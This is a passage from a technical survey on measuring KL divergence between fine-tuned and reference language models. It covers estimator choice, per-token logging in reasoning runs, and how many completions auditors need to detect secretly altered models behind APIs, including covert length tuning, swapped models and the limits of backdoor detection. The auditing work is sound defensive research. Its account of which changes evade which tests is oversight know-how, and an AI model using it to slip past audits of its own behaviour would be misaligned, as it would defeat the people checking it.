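| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO, IPO and SLiC | 1B to 6.9B | Supervised summariser | Reddit summary | Plotted | Often a quarter of the way through the data | – | – |
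| Brown and colleagues, KLQ and PPO | 1B | Supervised model | Summary or reply | Plotted | No clear peak | – | – |

The film-review run comes from *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025). Its row is the only one with a measured value given to two decimal places.

In the positive-style run, for example, the target of 10 nats over 24 tokens is about 0.42 nats per token. The lower bound is 2.65/10 = 0.27 completions at 5 per cent errors and 4.50/10 = 0.45 at 1 per cent, both of which round up to one. The normal approximation gives 5.41/10 = 0.54 and 10.82/10 = 1.08 at the same error rates, which round up to one and two.

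One completion is almost enough to tell the tuned model from the reference. Under the normal approximation, the log-likelihood ratio for one completion has a mean of 10 under the tuned model and −10 under the reference, with a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47, under both. An observer who answers "tuned" whenever the ratio is positive misidentifies either model 1.3 per cent of the time with one completion and less than 0.1 per cent of the time with two.

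These counts apply only if the observer samples the same way the researchers did when they measured D. For their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives the same summary of a given post. D is then zero on posts where the two models' summaries agree and infinite where they differ. An observer who can run both models needs only one post where the summaries differ to tell the models apart, whatever D is at ordinary temperatures.

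Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers only continuations that had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each one at that full stop. Cutting text cannot increase D, but selecting continuations with a full stop can change it in either direction. The labelers therefore judged text from a slightly different distribution than the one the controller held at 6 or 10 nats.

### Sampling error in D

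Researchers estimate D by averaging the log-likelihood ratios of N sampled completions, so the estimate has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single log ratio. Although D is never negative, the log ratio of a single completion can be. Under the normal approximation, it is negative for 1.3 per cent of completions at D = 10 and for 41 per cent at D = 0.1.

The average log ratio over a large batch should rarely be negative unless D is very close to zero. In a batch of 192, the size Brown and colleagues used, the chance is only about 1 in 1,000 even at D = 0.1. A clearly negative average later in training may mean that the text was not sampled from the model whose probabilities were used in the calculation, perhaps because the sampling temperature was different. For text from another distribution s, the average log ratio is D(s‖reference) − D(s‖tuned), which is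 negative whenever s is closer to the reference than to the tuned model.

Amini and colleagues compared several ways of estimating D. Their reference was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, and their tuned model was the same network after further training with DPO to write positive reviews. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from the dataset's evaluation set and drew 4,000 completions for each. They then computed each estimator repeatedly from 1, 5 or 10 completions per prompt to see how much its value varied.

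With one completion per prompt, the plain average gave a KL estimate of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Ten completions per prompt reduced the standard deviation to 0.05. The paper's description suggests that 0.16 is the standard deviation of the average over all 512 prompts. If so, a single log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512, or 3.6 nats, around the mean for its prompt.

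The normal tilt predicts a standard deviation of √(2 × 6.76), or 3.7 nats, which is close to the measured 3.6. Under best-of-n, it would be less than 1 nat. The match is some evidence that the normal approximation can work for a trained model, although it comes from one small model on one task and doesn't prove that the ratios are normal. If every prompt had the same D, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality would guarantee error rates of at most 5 per cent with seven completions, compared with one under the normal approximation. Differences in D between prompts would increase the number of completions needed for that guarantee, because the 3.6 nats doesn't include them.

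The paper's own estimator reduces the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation. The plain average uses the log-probability difference only for the token sampled at each position. The new estimator replaces this difference with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position, which averages over every token that could have been sampled. This leaves the mean unchanged, never increases the variance, and cannot give a negative result. It adds little computation because the model already computes the whole distribution to sample each token.

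In the film-review test, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one completion per prompt, so about half as many completions would give the same precision. This helps only in measuring D, because an observer trying to identify a model still has to use the ratios for the tokens that appeared. The number of completions the observer needs therefore depends on the larger spread of the plain ratios.

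Another common estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds q/p − 1 to each log-likelihood ratio, a term that has a mean of zero and makes every result non-negative. For whole completions, it averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more probable under the reference, which made q/p very large. In a normal tilt with D = 6.76, the standard deviation of q/p would be about 860. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability.

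Even this much error hardly changes the number of completions needed when D is this high. Schulman's estimate minus one standard deviation is 3.74 nats, for which the normal approximation gives two completions at 5 per cent error rates and three at 1 per cent. Adding one standard deviation gives one completion and two completions respectively, the same as for the better estimate of 6.76 nats.

Sampling error matters more when D is small. If the true value is 0.1 nats, telling the models apart with 5 per cent errors takes 55 completions under the normal approximation. An estimate of D from a batch of 192 completions has a standard error of about 0.03, so an estimate one standard error too low would suggest 80 completions, and one standard error too high would suggest 41. Measuring D to within 10 per cent (one standard error) takes 200/D completions under the same approximation, about 37 times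 as many as telling the models apart with 5 per cent errors.

Noise in the estimate can also affect training. Amini and colleagues repeated a reinforcement learning run five times with each of two estimators for the gradient of the KL penalty. The reward and D varied widely between runs with the plain estimator, but much less with the Rao–Blackwellised one. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models with the best available trade-off between reward and D, 76 per cent were trained with the Rao–Blackwellised estimator.

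A rare but extreme change can make all of these error estimates unreliable. In the earlier example, one completion in a hundred changes by 1,000 nats and D is about 10. About one in seven batches of 192 completions would contain no changed completion and give an estimate of −0.01 for D. A batch with one changed completion would give 5.2 nats, and a batch with two would give 10.4. A single batch could therefore suggest that training had done nothing, and the very large spread of the log-likelihood ratio would be visible only in the jumps between batches.

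## Reasoning models: KL logged per token over long answers

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The training loop is the same as in RLHF, except that the checker replaces the learned reward model. The model also writes out its working, which makes answers long. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. The model in *Ring-Zero* (2026) averaged 6,368 tokens on a set of competition problems that all the compared models solved, less than half of what the others used. Over answers this long, a change too small to notice at any single token can add up to a large D.

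### Runs without a KL penalty

Many of these runs set β to zero. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert argues that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, and says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help learning. Among his examples from 2026, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and his co-workers tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Training collapses became less severe but the reward fell, so they settled on β = 0.

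The penalty can still be useful. *Ring-Zero* reports that in an experiment on a smaller model without it, the log-probabilities computed by the training and inference software drifted apart until the reward crashed. With the penalty, training remained stable.

A run with β = 0 still has a KL divergence D from its starting model, and developers can log it if they keep a copy of that model. Lambert shows the KL curve for one such run, which applied GRPO directly to the base model OLMo-2-7B. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates. He gives no KL value from which to calculate a sample count. If a recipe uses no reference model, someone has to measure D afterwards by scoring sampled answers under the starting model.

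A curve labelled "KL" may also measure divergence from the policy that generated the training answers, rather than from the reference model. Lambert describes a shift towards limiting this divergence in recent recipes for tool-using models. That policy is usually only slightly older than the current one, so the divergence can stay tiny throughout a run even if the model ends up far from where it started.

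### From nats per token to nats per answer

If the log gives an average over all tokens in a batch, the conversion is

D = average KL per token × average number of tokens per answer.

A 10,000-token answer at 0.001 nats per token has a total KL of 10 nats, as does a 500-token answer at 0.02 nats per token. The table gives D for both lengths and the number of completions an observer needs for 5 per cent errors under the normal approximation.

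| KL per token (nats) | 500-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 nats, 109 completions | 1 nat, 6 completions |
| 0.001 | 0.5 nats, 11 completions | 10 nats, 1 completion |
| 0.02 | 10 nats, 1 completion | 200 nats, 1 completion |

Some software averages KL within each answer first and then across answers, and multiplying that average by the mean length doesn't generally give D. Suppose half of the answers have 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats per token, and the other half have 9,000 tokens at 0.001. Their totals are 10 and 9 nats, so D is 9.5. Averaging over all tokens gives 0.0019, and multiplying that by the mean length of 5,000 gives the correct 9.5 nats. Averaging the two per-answer figures gives 0.0055, and multiplying that by 5,000 gives 27.5 nats, almost three times the correct value.

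Short answers probably do have a higher average KL per token. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The KL at each position, averaged over two answers per problem, is largest at the start of the answer and then drops sharply. *Sparse but Critical*, from the Qwen team, reports a similar pattern in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a modest rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops.

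A per-token figure from one benchmark may not carry over to another with longer or shorter answers. If the first 20 tokens contribute a total of 5 nats and every later token contributes 0.001, a 1,000-token answer averages 0.006 nats per token and a 10,000-token answer averages 0.0015. Applying the shorter answer's average to the longer one would give a total of 60 nats instead of 15.

### What else the log has to specify

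Reports of KL should identify the reference model and when it was last updated. Many reasoning runs start directly from a pretrained model, so their KL covers the whole distance from pretraining, whereas the summarisation runs measured KL from a supervised model. Some training methods also update the reference during the run. If developers replace it with the current policy whenever the KL reaches 3 nats, the logged KL never exceeds 3, however far the policy has moved from the original model. After three such replacements, the KL from the original could be 27 nats if the square roots of the three KLs add up, or nearly zero if the policy has returned to where it started. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) raises the same problem, although its reference is a moving average that follows the policy gradually.

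Sampling settings also affect the KL. Reasoning models often run with top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 95 per cent. The tuned model may then pick a token that the reference's own cutoff excludes. This makes the KL infinite, and that one token proves that the reference did not write the answer. The Qwen team chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it stays finite in such cases. A KL value logged at temperature 1 with no cutoff doesn't describe what an observer of the deployed model would see.

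### Three estimators: k1, k2 and k3

Training software estimates D from the tokens that the model happened to sample. Let ℓ be the log-likelihood ratio of one sampled token, given the text before it. The three common estimators are

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1.

The mean of k1 over the tuned model's tokens is the KL by definition. The mean of Schulman's k3 estimator is also the KL, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often prefer k3 for its lower variance. *EMA Policy Gradient* points out that the mean of k2 is generally not the KL.

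All three estimators agree when the change at a token is small. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens and the tuned model gives one of them 51 per cent, each estimator averages 0.0002 nats. They disagree when the change is large. Suppose the reference opens half of its answers with one word and half with another, and training raises the first word's share to 99.99 per cent.

| Estimator | Value when the favoured word appears | Value when the alternative appears | True mean |
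|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −8.5 | 0.692 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 36 | 0.244 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 4,990 | 0.692 |

A batch of 512 answers has a 95 per cent chance of containing no alternative opening. In that case, the log shows 0.69 nats for this position under k1 and 0.19 under k3, although both estimators have the same expected value. If one alternative appears, the k3 average jumps to about 9.9. Reasoning runs seem to change openings more than anything else, so a k3 log could often be well below the true KL, with occasional spikes that look like faults.

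More data won't always close the gap. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the mean of k3 as an "unnormalized" KL, which is the KL plus the reference's total probability minus the tuned model's. Both totals are normally 1 and cancel. But if the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, the alternative opening can never appear, and the reference's probability over the words that can appear is only 0.5. The mean of k3 is then 0.19, half a nat below the KL, however many samples are drawn.

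The logged value also depends on whether the software applies the estimator to tokens or to whole answers. Under the normal approximation with D = 10, k2 computed from the log ratio of a whole answer averages D + D²/2, or 60 nats. If tuning changed each token's probability only slightly, the sum of the per-token k2 values would be close to 10 nats.

In runs with a penalty, the effect of β depends on the estimator and on whether it is placed in the reward or the loss. InstructGPT's developers subtracted the penalty from the reward, while GRPO's usual implementation puts k3 directly into the loss. Shah and colleagues show that k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for D on average, but k1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. When they tried k1 in the loss on mathematics problems at four values of β, training was unstable at two of them for Qwen2.5-7B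 and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

With k3 in the loss, the gradient at each token follows the reverse KL, D(reference‖tuned), instead of D. k2 is a biased estimator of D, but using it in the loss gives the correct gradient at each token. A positive β in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence that training limited D, and an estimator that suits training may be a poor one to report.

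### One run worked through

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, report KL values for a run with no KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 140 steps on 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and allowing up to 16,000 tokens per answer. They also fine-tuned the same base model on correct solutions to those problems from a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct. One fine-tuned version learned from the larger model's long "thinking" mode and another from its ordinary mode.

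The model trained by reinforcement learning had a KL from the base model of 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The supervised model taught in the ordinary mode had a KL of 0.372 and 0.283 on the same tests. Huan and colleagues describe these as shifts in token distributions, which suggests averages per token, but their account of the measurement doesn't state the unit, direction, estimator or average answer length.

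On MATH-500, the base model got 60.4 per cent right and the model trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8 per cent. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between whole answers must be at least the KL between those two pass rates, which is 0.18 nats in one direction and 0.24 in the other. Both exceed 0.084, so that figure can't be the KL between whole answers, provided that the sampling settings were similar in the two measurements.

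If the logged values are per-token averages of D, multiplying them by the answer length gives D for the whole answer. The lengths used below, 1,000 tokens for mathematics and 300 for instructions, are guesses.

| Model and prompts | Nats per token | Assumed tokens | D (nats) | Floor, 5% / 1% | Normal, 5% / 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 0.084 | 1,000 | 84 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
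| Reinforcement learning, IFEval | 0.019 | 300 | 5.7 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Supervised, MATH-500 | 0.372 | 1,000 | 372 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Supervised, IFEval | 0.283 | 300 | 85 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The guesses matter little for competition-style problems. Under the normal approximation, one completion is enough for 5 per cent errors once D reaches 5.41 nats, which takes 65 tokens at 0.084 nats per token. For 1 per cent errors it takes 129 tokens, and few worked solutions are that short. On IFEval the thresholds are 285 and 570 tokens, so answer length does affect whether one completion is enough or a few are needed. The assumption that the change is spread fairly evenly over answers is weaker, since a change confined to a few of them would require more completions.

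Ziegler and colleagues' positive-style run had a KL target of 0.42 nats per token, five times the figure for this reasoning model on mathematics, but its continuations were only 24 tokens long, so the total was 10 nats per continuation. The reasoning model looks much closer to its reference in the per-token log, but is probably much further away over a whole answer because its answers are much longer.

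### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning produced 4.4 times as much KL per token as reinforcement learning, and on instructions it produced 15 times as much. Accuracy on IFEval was 69.2 per cent for the base model, 70.0 after reinforcement learning and 41.4 after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison used one base model and one learning rate for each method, so the exact ratios are only a rough guide.

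Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, varied the settings much more. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks to see how much each had forgotten. At the same accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had forgotten more than the GRPO models, whose benchmark scores hardly changed.

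The KL from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. A quadratic curve explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification task with about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints from partway through training, it explained 96 per cent. The researchers call their predictor "forward KL", but it is D(original‖tuned), the reverse KL in the terms used here. D itself explained 93 per cent in the small task, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure.

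To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Training on the model's own answers produced a smaller KL than training on fixed data, whether or not the method penalised wrong answers. The choice of data seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

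*Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses simple bell-shaped distributions to compare how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the starting policy has several peaks, which is arguably closer to a language model, reinforcement learning forgets less. With a single peak, supervised fine-tuning can forget less, as intuition about the two KL directions suggests. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a KL averaged over the training data, which pushes the model to cover everything in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a KL averaged over the model's own output, which lets the model concentrate on a few good answers and, one might think, abandon the rest.

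Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest D, under idealised conditions that they acknowledge real networks don't meet. If the network can represent it, that policy is the reference restricted to its correct answers, and its D on each prompt is minus the log of the reference's pass rate. Even if Qwen3-14B-Base solved 60.4 per cent of MATH-500 every time and the rest only once in a million attempts, the average D would be only 5.5 nats. At 0.084 nats per token, Huan and colleagues' model passes that within 66 tokens, although it doesn't solve every problem. Reinforcement learning may stay closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning, but this run moved much further than correctness required. The excess could come from changes in length, wording or format that weren't directly rewarded.

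The sparse changes reported in *Sparse but Critical* can also produce a large D. The Qwen team found that reinforcement learning altered far fewer positions than supervised fine-tuning did. Their word clouds of heavily changed tokens use a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.1 as the threshold. KL is always at least twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so each of these positions adds at least 0.2 nats. Thirty of them in an answer of several thousand tokens would be under 1 per cent of the text but would bring D to at least 6 nats. Under the normal approximation, that is enough for an observer to identify the model from one answer with a 5 per cent error rate.

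## Experiments that counted the completions needed for detection

The conversions so far start from D and predict a number of completions. Harris and colleagues instead ran a detection test and counted the completions it needed. They don't report D, so we can only infer it from the count by reversing the conversion.

### Detecting a model tuned to write longer answers

In the scenario, a hosting company charges by the token and secretly tunes an open model to give longer answers. An outside auditor has the original model, sees the answers, and wants to detect the change. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Every completion continued the same prompt, "Once upon a time", and the reward during tuning was the number of characters in the completion.

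Harris and colleagues compared three auditors. Each used the sequential likelihood-ratio test at a 5 per cent false-alarm level, raising an alarm when the running product of likelihood ratios passed 20. The first knew the deployed model exactly and used its probabilities. The second knew only the reference and the company's incentive, and trained a stand-in for the deployed model by the same method. The third trained ten candidates with different KL coefficients and averaged their likelihood ratios, which gives a mixture test.

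The table gives the number of completions before the alarm, averaged over 100 trials, and the false-alarm rates when the reference wrote the completions. The margin is how far below zero the experimenters set the reference's average reward. With a larger margin, the company has to move further from the reference before it benefits from cheating.

| Model and margin | Deployed model known | Stand-in | Mixture | False alarms, in the same order | Smallest possible D (nats) |
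|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0%, 0%, 9% | 3.0 |
| Llama, 0.01 | 2.49 | 6.61 | 20.36 | 4%, 6%, 20% | 1.2 |
| Llama, 0.1 | 1.89 | 5.31 | 9.47 | 3%, 1%, 15% | 1.6 |
| Llama, 0.2 | 1.75 | 4.40 | 6.23 | 4%, 3%, 9% | 1.7 |

The last column gives the lower bound on D from the sequential bound, which is ln 20 (3.00) divided by the average count in the second column. The true values of D are probably higher, because the total log-likelihood ratio usually overshoots ln 20 when the alarm goes off.

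For Qwen the overshoot could be large. An average of 1.00 over 100 trials means that the test stopped at the first completion every time, so all 100 log-likelihood ratios were above 3.0. If D were 3.0, this could happen only if the ratio hardly varied between completions. Under the normal approximation, D must be at least about 12 nats for this result to have a 5 per cent chance. For Llama, the same approximation, allowing for overshoot, gives a D between about 1.9 and 3.1 nats.

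At those values, the formula 5.41/D gives three and two completions for 5 per cent errors. That agrees with the measured averages of 2.49 and 1.75, but it is hardly an independent check, because the values of D came from those averages. The averages also don't show how much trials vary. With a D of 3 and normal log ratios, about one trial in six needs more than two completions.

The appendix lists no KL values, but it gives β for each model, which allows an estimate in this game. At the equilibrium, the normalising constant Z of the exponential tilt equals 1, so a completion's log-likelihood ratio is its reward divided by β. The reference's average reward is minus the margin, so for an exact tilt the reverse KL is the margin divided by β. This gives 11.7 nats for Qwen and 0.11, 1.2 and 3.3 nats for the three Llama settings.

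The Qwen and last Llama figures fit the counts well. Under the normal approximation, Qwen's 11.7 nats in both directions would give an average of about 1.04 completions, and the Llama figure would give about 1.7. The 0.11 nats is hard to reconcile with the data, because a reverse KL that low would require at least 25 completions for 5 per cent errors, yet the auditor who knew the deployed model needed 2.49 on average. This model was probably far from an exact tilt; each policy had only 15 optimisation steps.

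The experiment is an easy case for detection because a reward for length probably affects nearly every completion, and using a single prompt removes variation between topics.

### The cost of guessing the tuned model

When the auditor scores completions with a stand-in, the average log-likelihood ratio per completion falls from D to

D(deployed‖reference) − D(deployed‖stand-in).

For Llama, this raised the average number of completions needed by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. If the overshoot were the same in both tests, the deployed model's divergence from the stand-in would be about 60 per cent of its divergence from the reference. The deployed model and the stand-in had the same reward and the same β, so most of the divergence between them presumably comes from randomness in training. If that divergence were larger than D, the running total would drift downwards and the auditor might never raise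 the alarm.

The mixture test should need few extra completions if one candidate is good. When the other nine contribute nothing, the best candidate's product has to reach 200 instead of 20. That takes another ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and makes the test at most 1.8 times as slow as using that candidate alone. Compared with the test that used the stand-in, the mixture was 1.4 times as slow at the largest margin and 3.1 times as slow at the smallest. Because 3.1 is above the 1.8 limit, probably none of the ten candidates was as close to the deployed model as the stand-in at the smallest margin.

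The mixture's false-alarm rates of 9 to 20 per cent are unexpectedly high. An average of exact likelihood ratios, like a single ratio, should pass 20 in at most 5 per cent of trials, and 20 false alarms in 100 is far too many to be chance. Harris and colleagues don't explain the excess. The software that scored the completions may have assigned slightly different probabilities from the software that sampled them, and small differences per token can add up over as many as 2,048 tokens. Whatever the cause, the mixture's stopping times look better than they would at a true 5 per cent level.

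### Observers who see only text

Most customers of a language model send prompts through a provider's interface (API) and get text back. They can't compute the model's probabilities and don't know how someone might have changed it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this situation, in which the user compares a batch of completions from the API with a batch from a trusted copy of the model.

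The comparison counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. If completions match more often within each batch than between batches, the two sources differ. To set the threshold, the test repeatedly draws both batches from the reference and records how large the difference gets by chance.

The main experiments tested for quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the models continued each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, or 250 per source, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

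The same test also detected fine-tuning. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and the test's power was above 50 per cent after one pass through the data, or 42 optimisation steps. This held even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia fragments.

The KL floor applies to these tests too. The completions from the trusted copy have the same distribution whether or not the API serves a changed model, so they add nothing to the divergence between the two hypotheses, and only the 250 completions from the API count. For a power of 77.4 per cent, the floor implies that D was at least 0.007 nats per completion, and for a power of 50 per cent, at least 0.003. These bounds are so low that they give almost no information about how far the model had moved. The number of completions a test needs gives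 a useful estimate of D only if the test is efficient, because otherwise it depends mostly on the test.

An observer who doesn't know how tuning changed the model can need far more completions to detect the change. Suppose the reference chooses among a million equally likely completions, and tuning confines the model to a random half of them, so D is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An observer who knows which half needs five completions, as in the earlier pass/fail example. One who knows the reference perfectly but not which half learns nothing from any single completion, and must rely on the tuned model repeating completions twice as often. Telling the two repetition rates apart with 5 per cent errors takes nearly 6,000 completions, and this number grows with the square root of the number of possible completions.

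Real tuning is easier to detect than this, because it usually changes features that many completions share, such as length, tone or opening words. Counting matching tokens picks up some of those features. Gao, Liang and Guestrin also tried a test that checks only for identical completions, and its power fell quickly as completions grew from 1 token to 50. The token-matching test retained the most power.

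Commercial APIs often return characters rather than tokens, which weakens the test. Even with characters, it always detected the replacement of one model by another, except between some Llama models, where power was about 75 per cent. In the summer of 2024, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints as different from Meta's published weights. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be tuning, quantisation or a wrongly implemented sampling setting.

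### Tests that follow one behaviour

An auditor may care only whether a model has become more toxic, or worse at translation. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give both models the same prompts, score each answer between 0 and 1 for the behaviour, and test the scores sequentially. The test works like a series of bets. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, sets each bet on how the next pair of scores will differ. The auditor's stake starts at 1, and the test reports a change when the stake reaches 20, the same threshold as in the likelihood-ratio test.

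The betting rules limit how quickly the test can detect a difference, regardless of D. Each pair of answers multiplies the stake by less than 2, so the stake is still below 16 after four pairs, and the test needs at least five even if the two models never produce the same score. In practice it needs many more, because the network has to learn what has changed before it can bet well.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and saved ten checkpoints of each. Their test used toxicity scores and up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, it detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original. False-alarm rates stayed below 5 per cent. The difference between the translations of Llama 3 and those of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, was larger,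 and 100 samples were enough to detect it in nearly every run.

Reducing an answer to one score discards most of its log-likelihood ratio. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves a bound for a sequential test on labelled outputs that has the same form as the one for likelihood ratios. A test with power close to one needs at least about

ln(1/false-alarm rate)/G*

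draws, where G* takes the place of D and depends on what the labels reveal. By this formula, a test that needs 300 draws at a 5 per cent level is gaining about 0.01 nats from each. The completions themselves might differ by several nats.

A behavioural test can also miss the change entirely. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which alter a model's answers only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Adding ordinary prompts wouldn't help, since the trigger may never appear in them.

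### Partial access to probabilities

Anyone with enough computing power can calculate an open-weight reference model's probabilities, even if the API reveals none of its own. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use these probabilities to get more information from each completion. For each prompt, they request one completion from the API and draw many from the reference. They score each completion by how high its tokens rank among the reference's predictions, then record the percentile of the API completion's score among the reference completions' scores.

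If the API serves the reference, these percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. A standard test can check for any departure from uniformity, so the auditor doesn't need to know what kind of change to expect. This is close to the percentile test for best-of-n, with a generic score in place of the reward model. The test cannot detect a change that leaves the score's distribution the same. Of five candidate scores, the average logarithm of the token ranks separated models best, ahead of the log-likelihood. Zhu and colleagues report that, with the same number of API calls, their test has higher power than the token-matching test for detecting quantisation, hidden jailbreaking prompts, fine-tuning and outright replacement of the model.

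They also consider a provider that sends only some requests to the altered model. KL divergence is convex, so if one request in ten goes to a model 10 nats from the reference, the service as a whole is at most 1 nat from the reference. The lower bound on the number of completions needed for detection rises from one to three, but the number actually needed is close to 30, as in the earlier example of a model that changes one completion in ten.

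Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text. Their test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and compares the average log-probabilities over 10 requests to each model.

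The KL floor doesn't limit an observer who reads exact probabilities, because it assumes that all the evidence comes from sampled completions. If D is 0.0001 nats, no test of sampled text can reach 5 per cent errors with fewer than 26,500 completions, but this observer could see the change in a single request. In practice, log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, so the test has to average over several requests.

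Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared the methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The log-probability test had an AUC of 0.915 and the token-matching test 0.670, even though the token-matching test used 25 prompts with 10 completions each. All the methods did poorly on models tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Harris and colleagues detected other LoRA-tuned models within a few completions, so the difficulty presumably came from how little the benchmark's versions had changed and what the observer could compute.

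### Chosen prompts and decoding settings

An observer who can choose the prompt and the temperature may detect a tiny change to a model from its text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely, and sample responses to them at the lowest temperature available. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the weights becomes very easy to detect if the top two tokens are tied and impossible to detect otherwise.

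Suppose two tokens are tied, and tuning raises the first one's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by 0.01. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent. D is about 0.0000125 nats, and an observer needs more than 200,000 samples to keep errors to 5 per cent. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises the probability from 50 to 99.995 per cent. D is then 0.69 nats, and an observer who knows which token to expect needs five samples. If the first token's logit had instead been 1 higher than the second's before tuning, both models would always choose the first token at the low temperature, and the observer could not tell them apart with any number of samples.

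Their test used five such prompts with three one-token samples each, after taking 50 samples per prompt to establish the starting distribution. Its AUC was 0.9 on altered versions of nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, and 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.9 would mean an error rate of about 18 per cent in each direction, well above 5 per cent. At the same cost, the token-matching test at temperature 0 reached an AUC of 0.61.

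The 15 samples don't include the requests used to search for suitable prompts. That search took up to 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs and failed on about a fifth of the 131 endpoints tried. Once found, the prompts are cheap to reuse. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the test found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a model replacement in the provider's public changelog.

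The same sensitivity makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether a model has been retrained, because changing the sampling settings also changes the distribution. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 is an exponential tilt at each token, with the token's log-probability as the reward. If the log-probability has a variance of 1 at a typical position, the weak-tilt formula gives about 0.006 nats per token, or 3.1 nats over 500 tokens. The temperature change therefore moves the distribution about as far as the Llama models in Harris and colleagues' experiment had moved, without changing the weights.

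Harris and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens. Richter and colleagues measured how much a change of sampling settings alone shifted Llama 3's toxicity scores, then set their test to ignore shifts up to that size. This tolerance was a twentieth of the distance between Llama 3's scores and those of a version tuned to refuse less often. The test still detected all five models that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, using up to 4,000 samples per run.

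## How much behaviour can change at a given KL value

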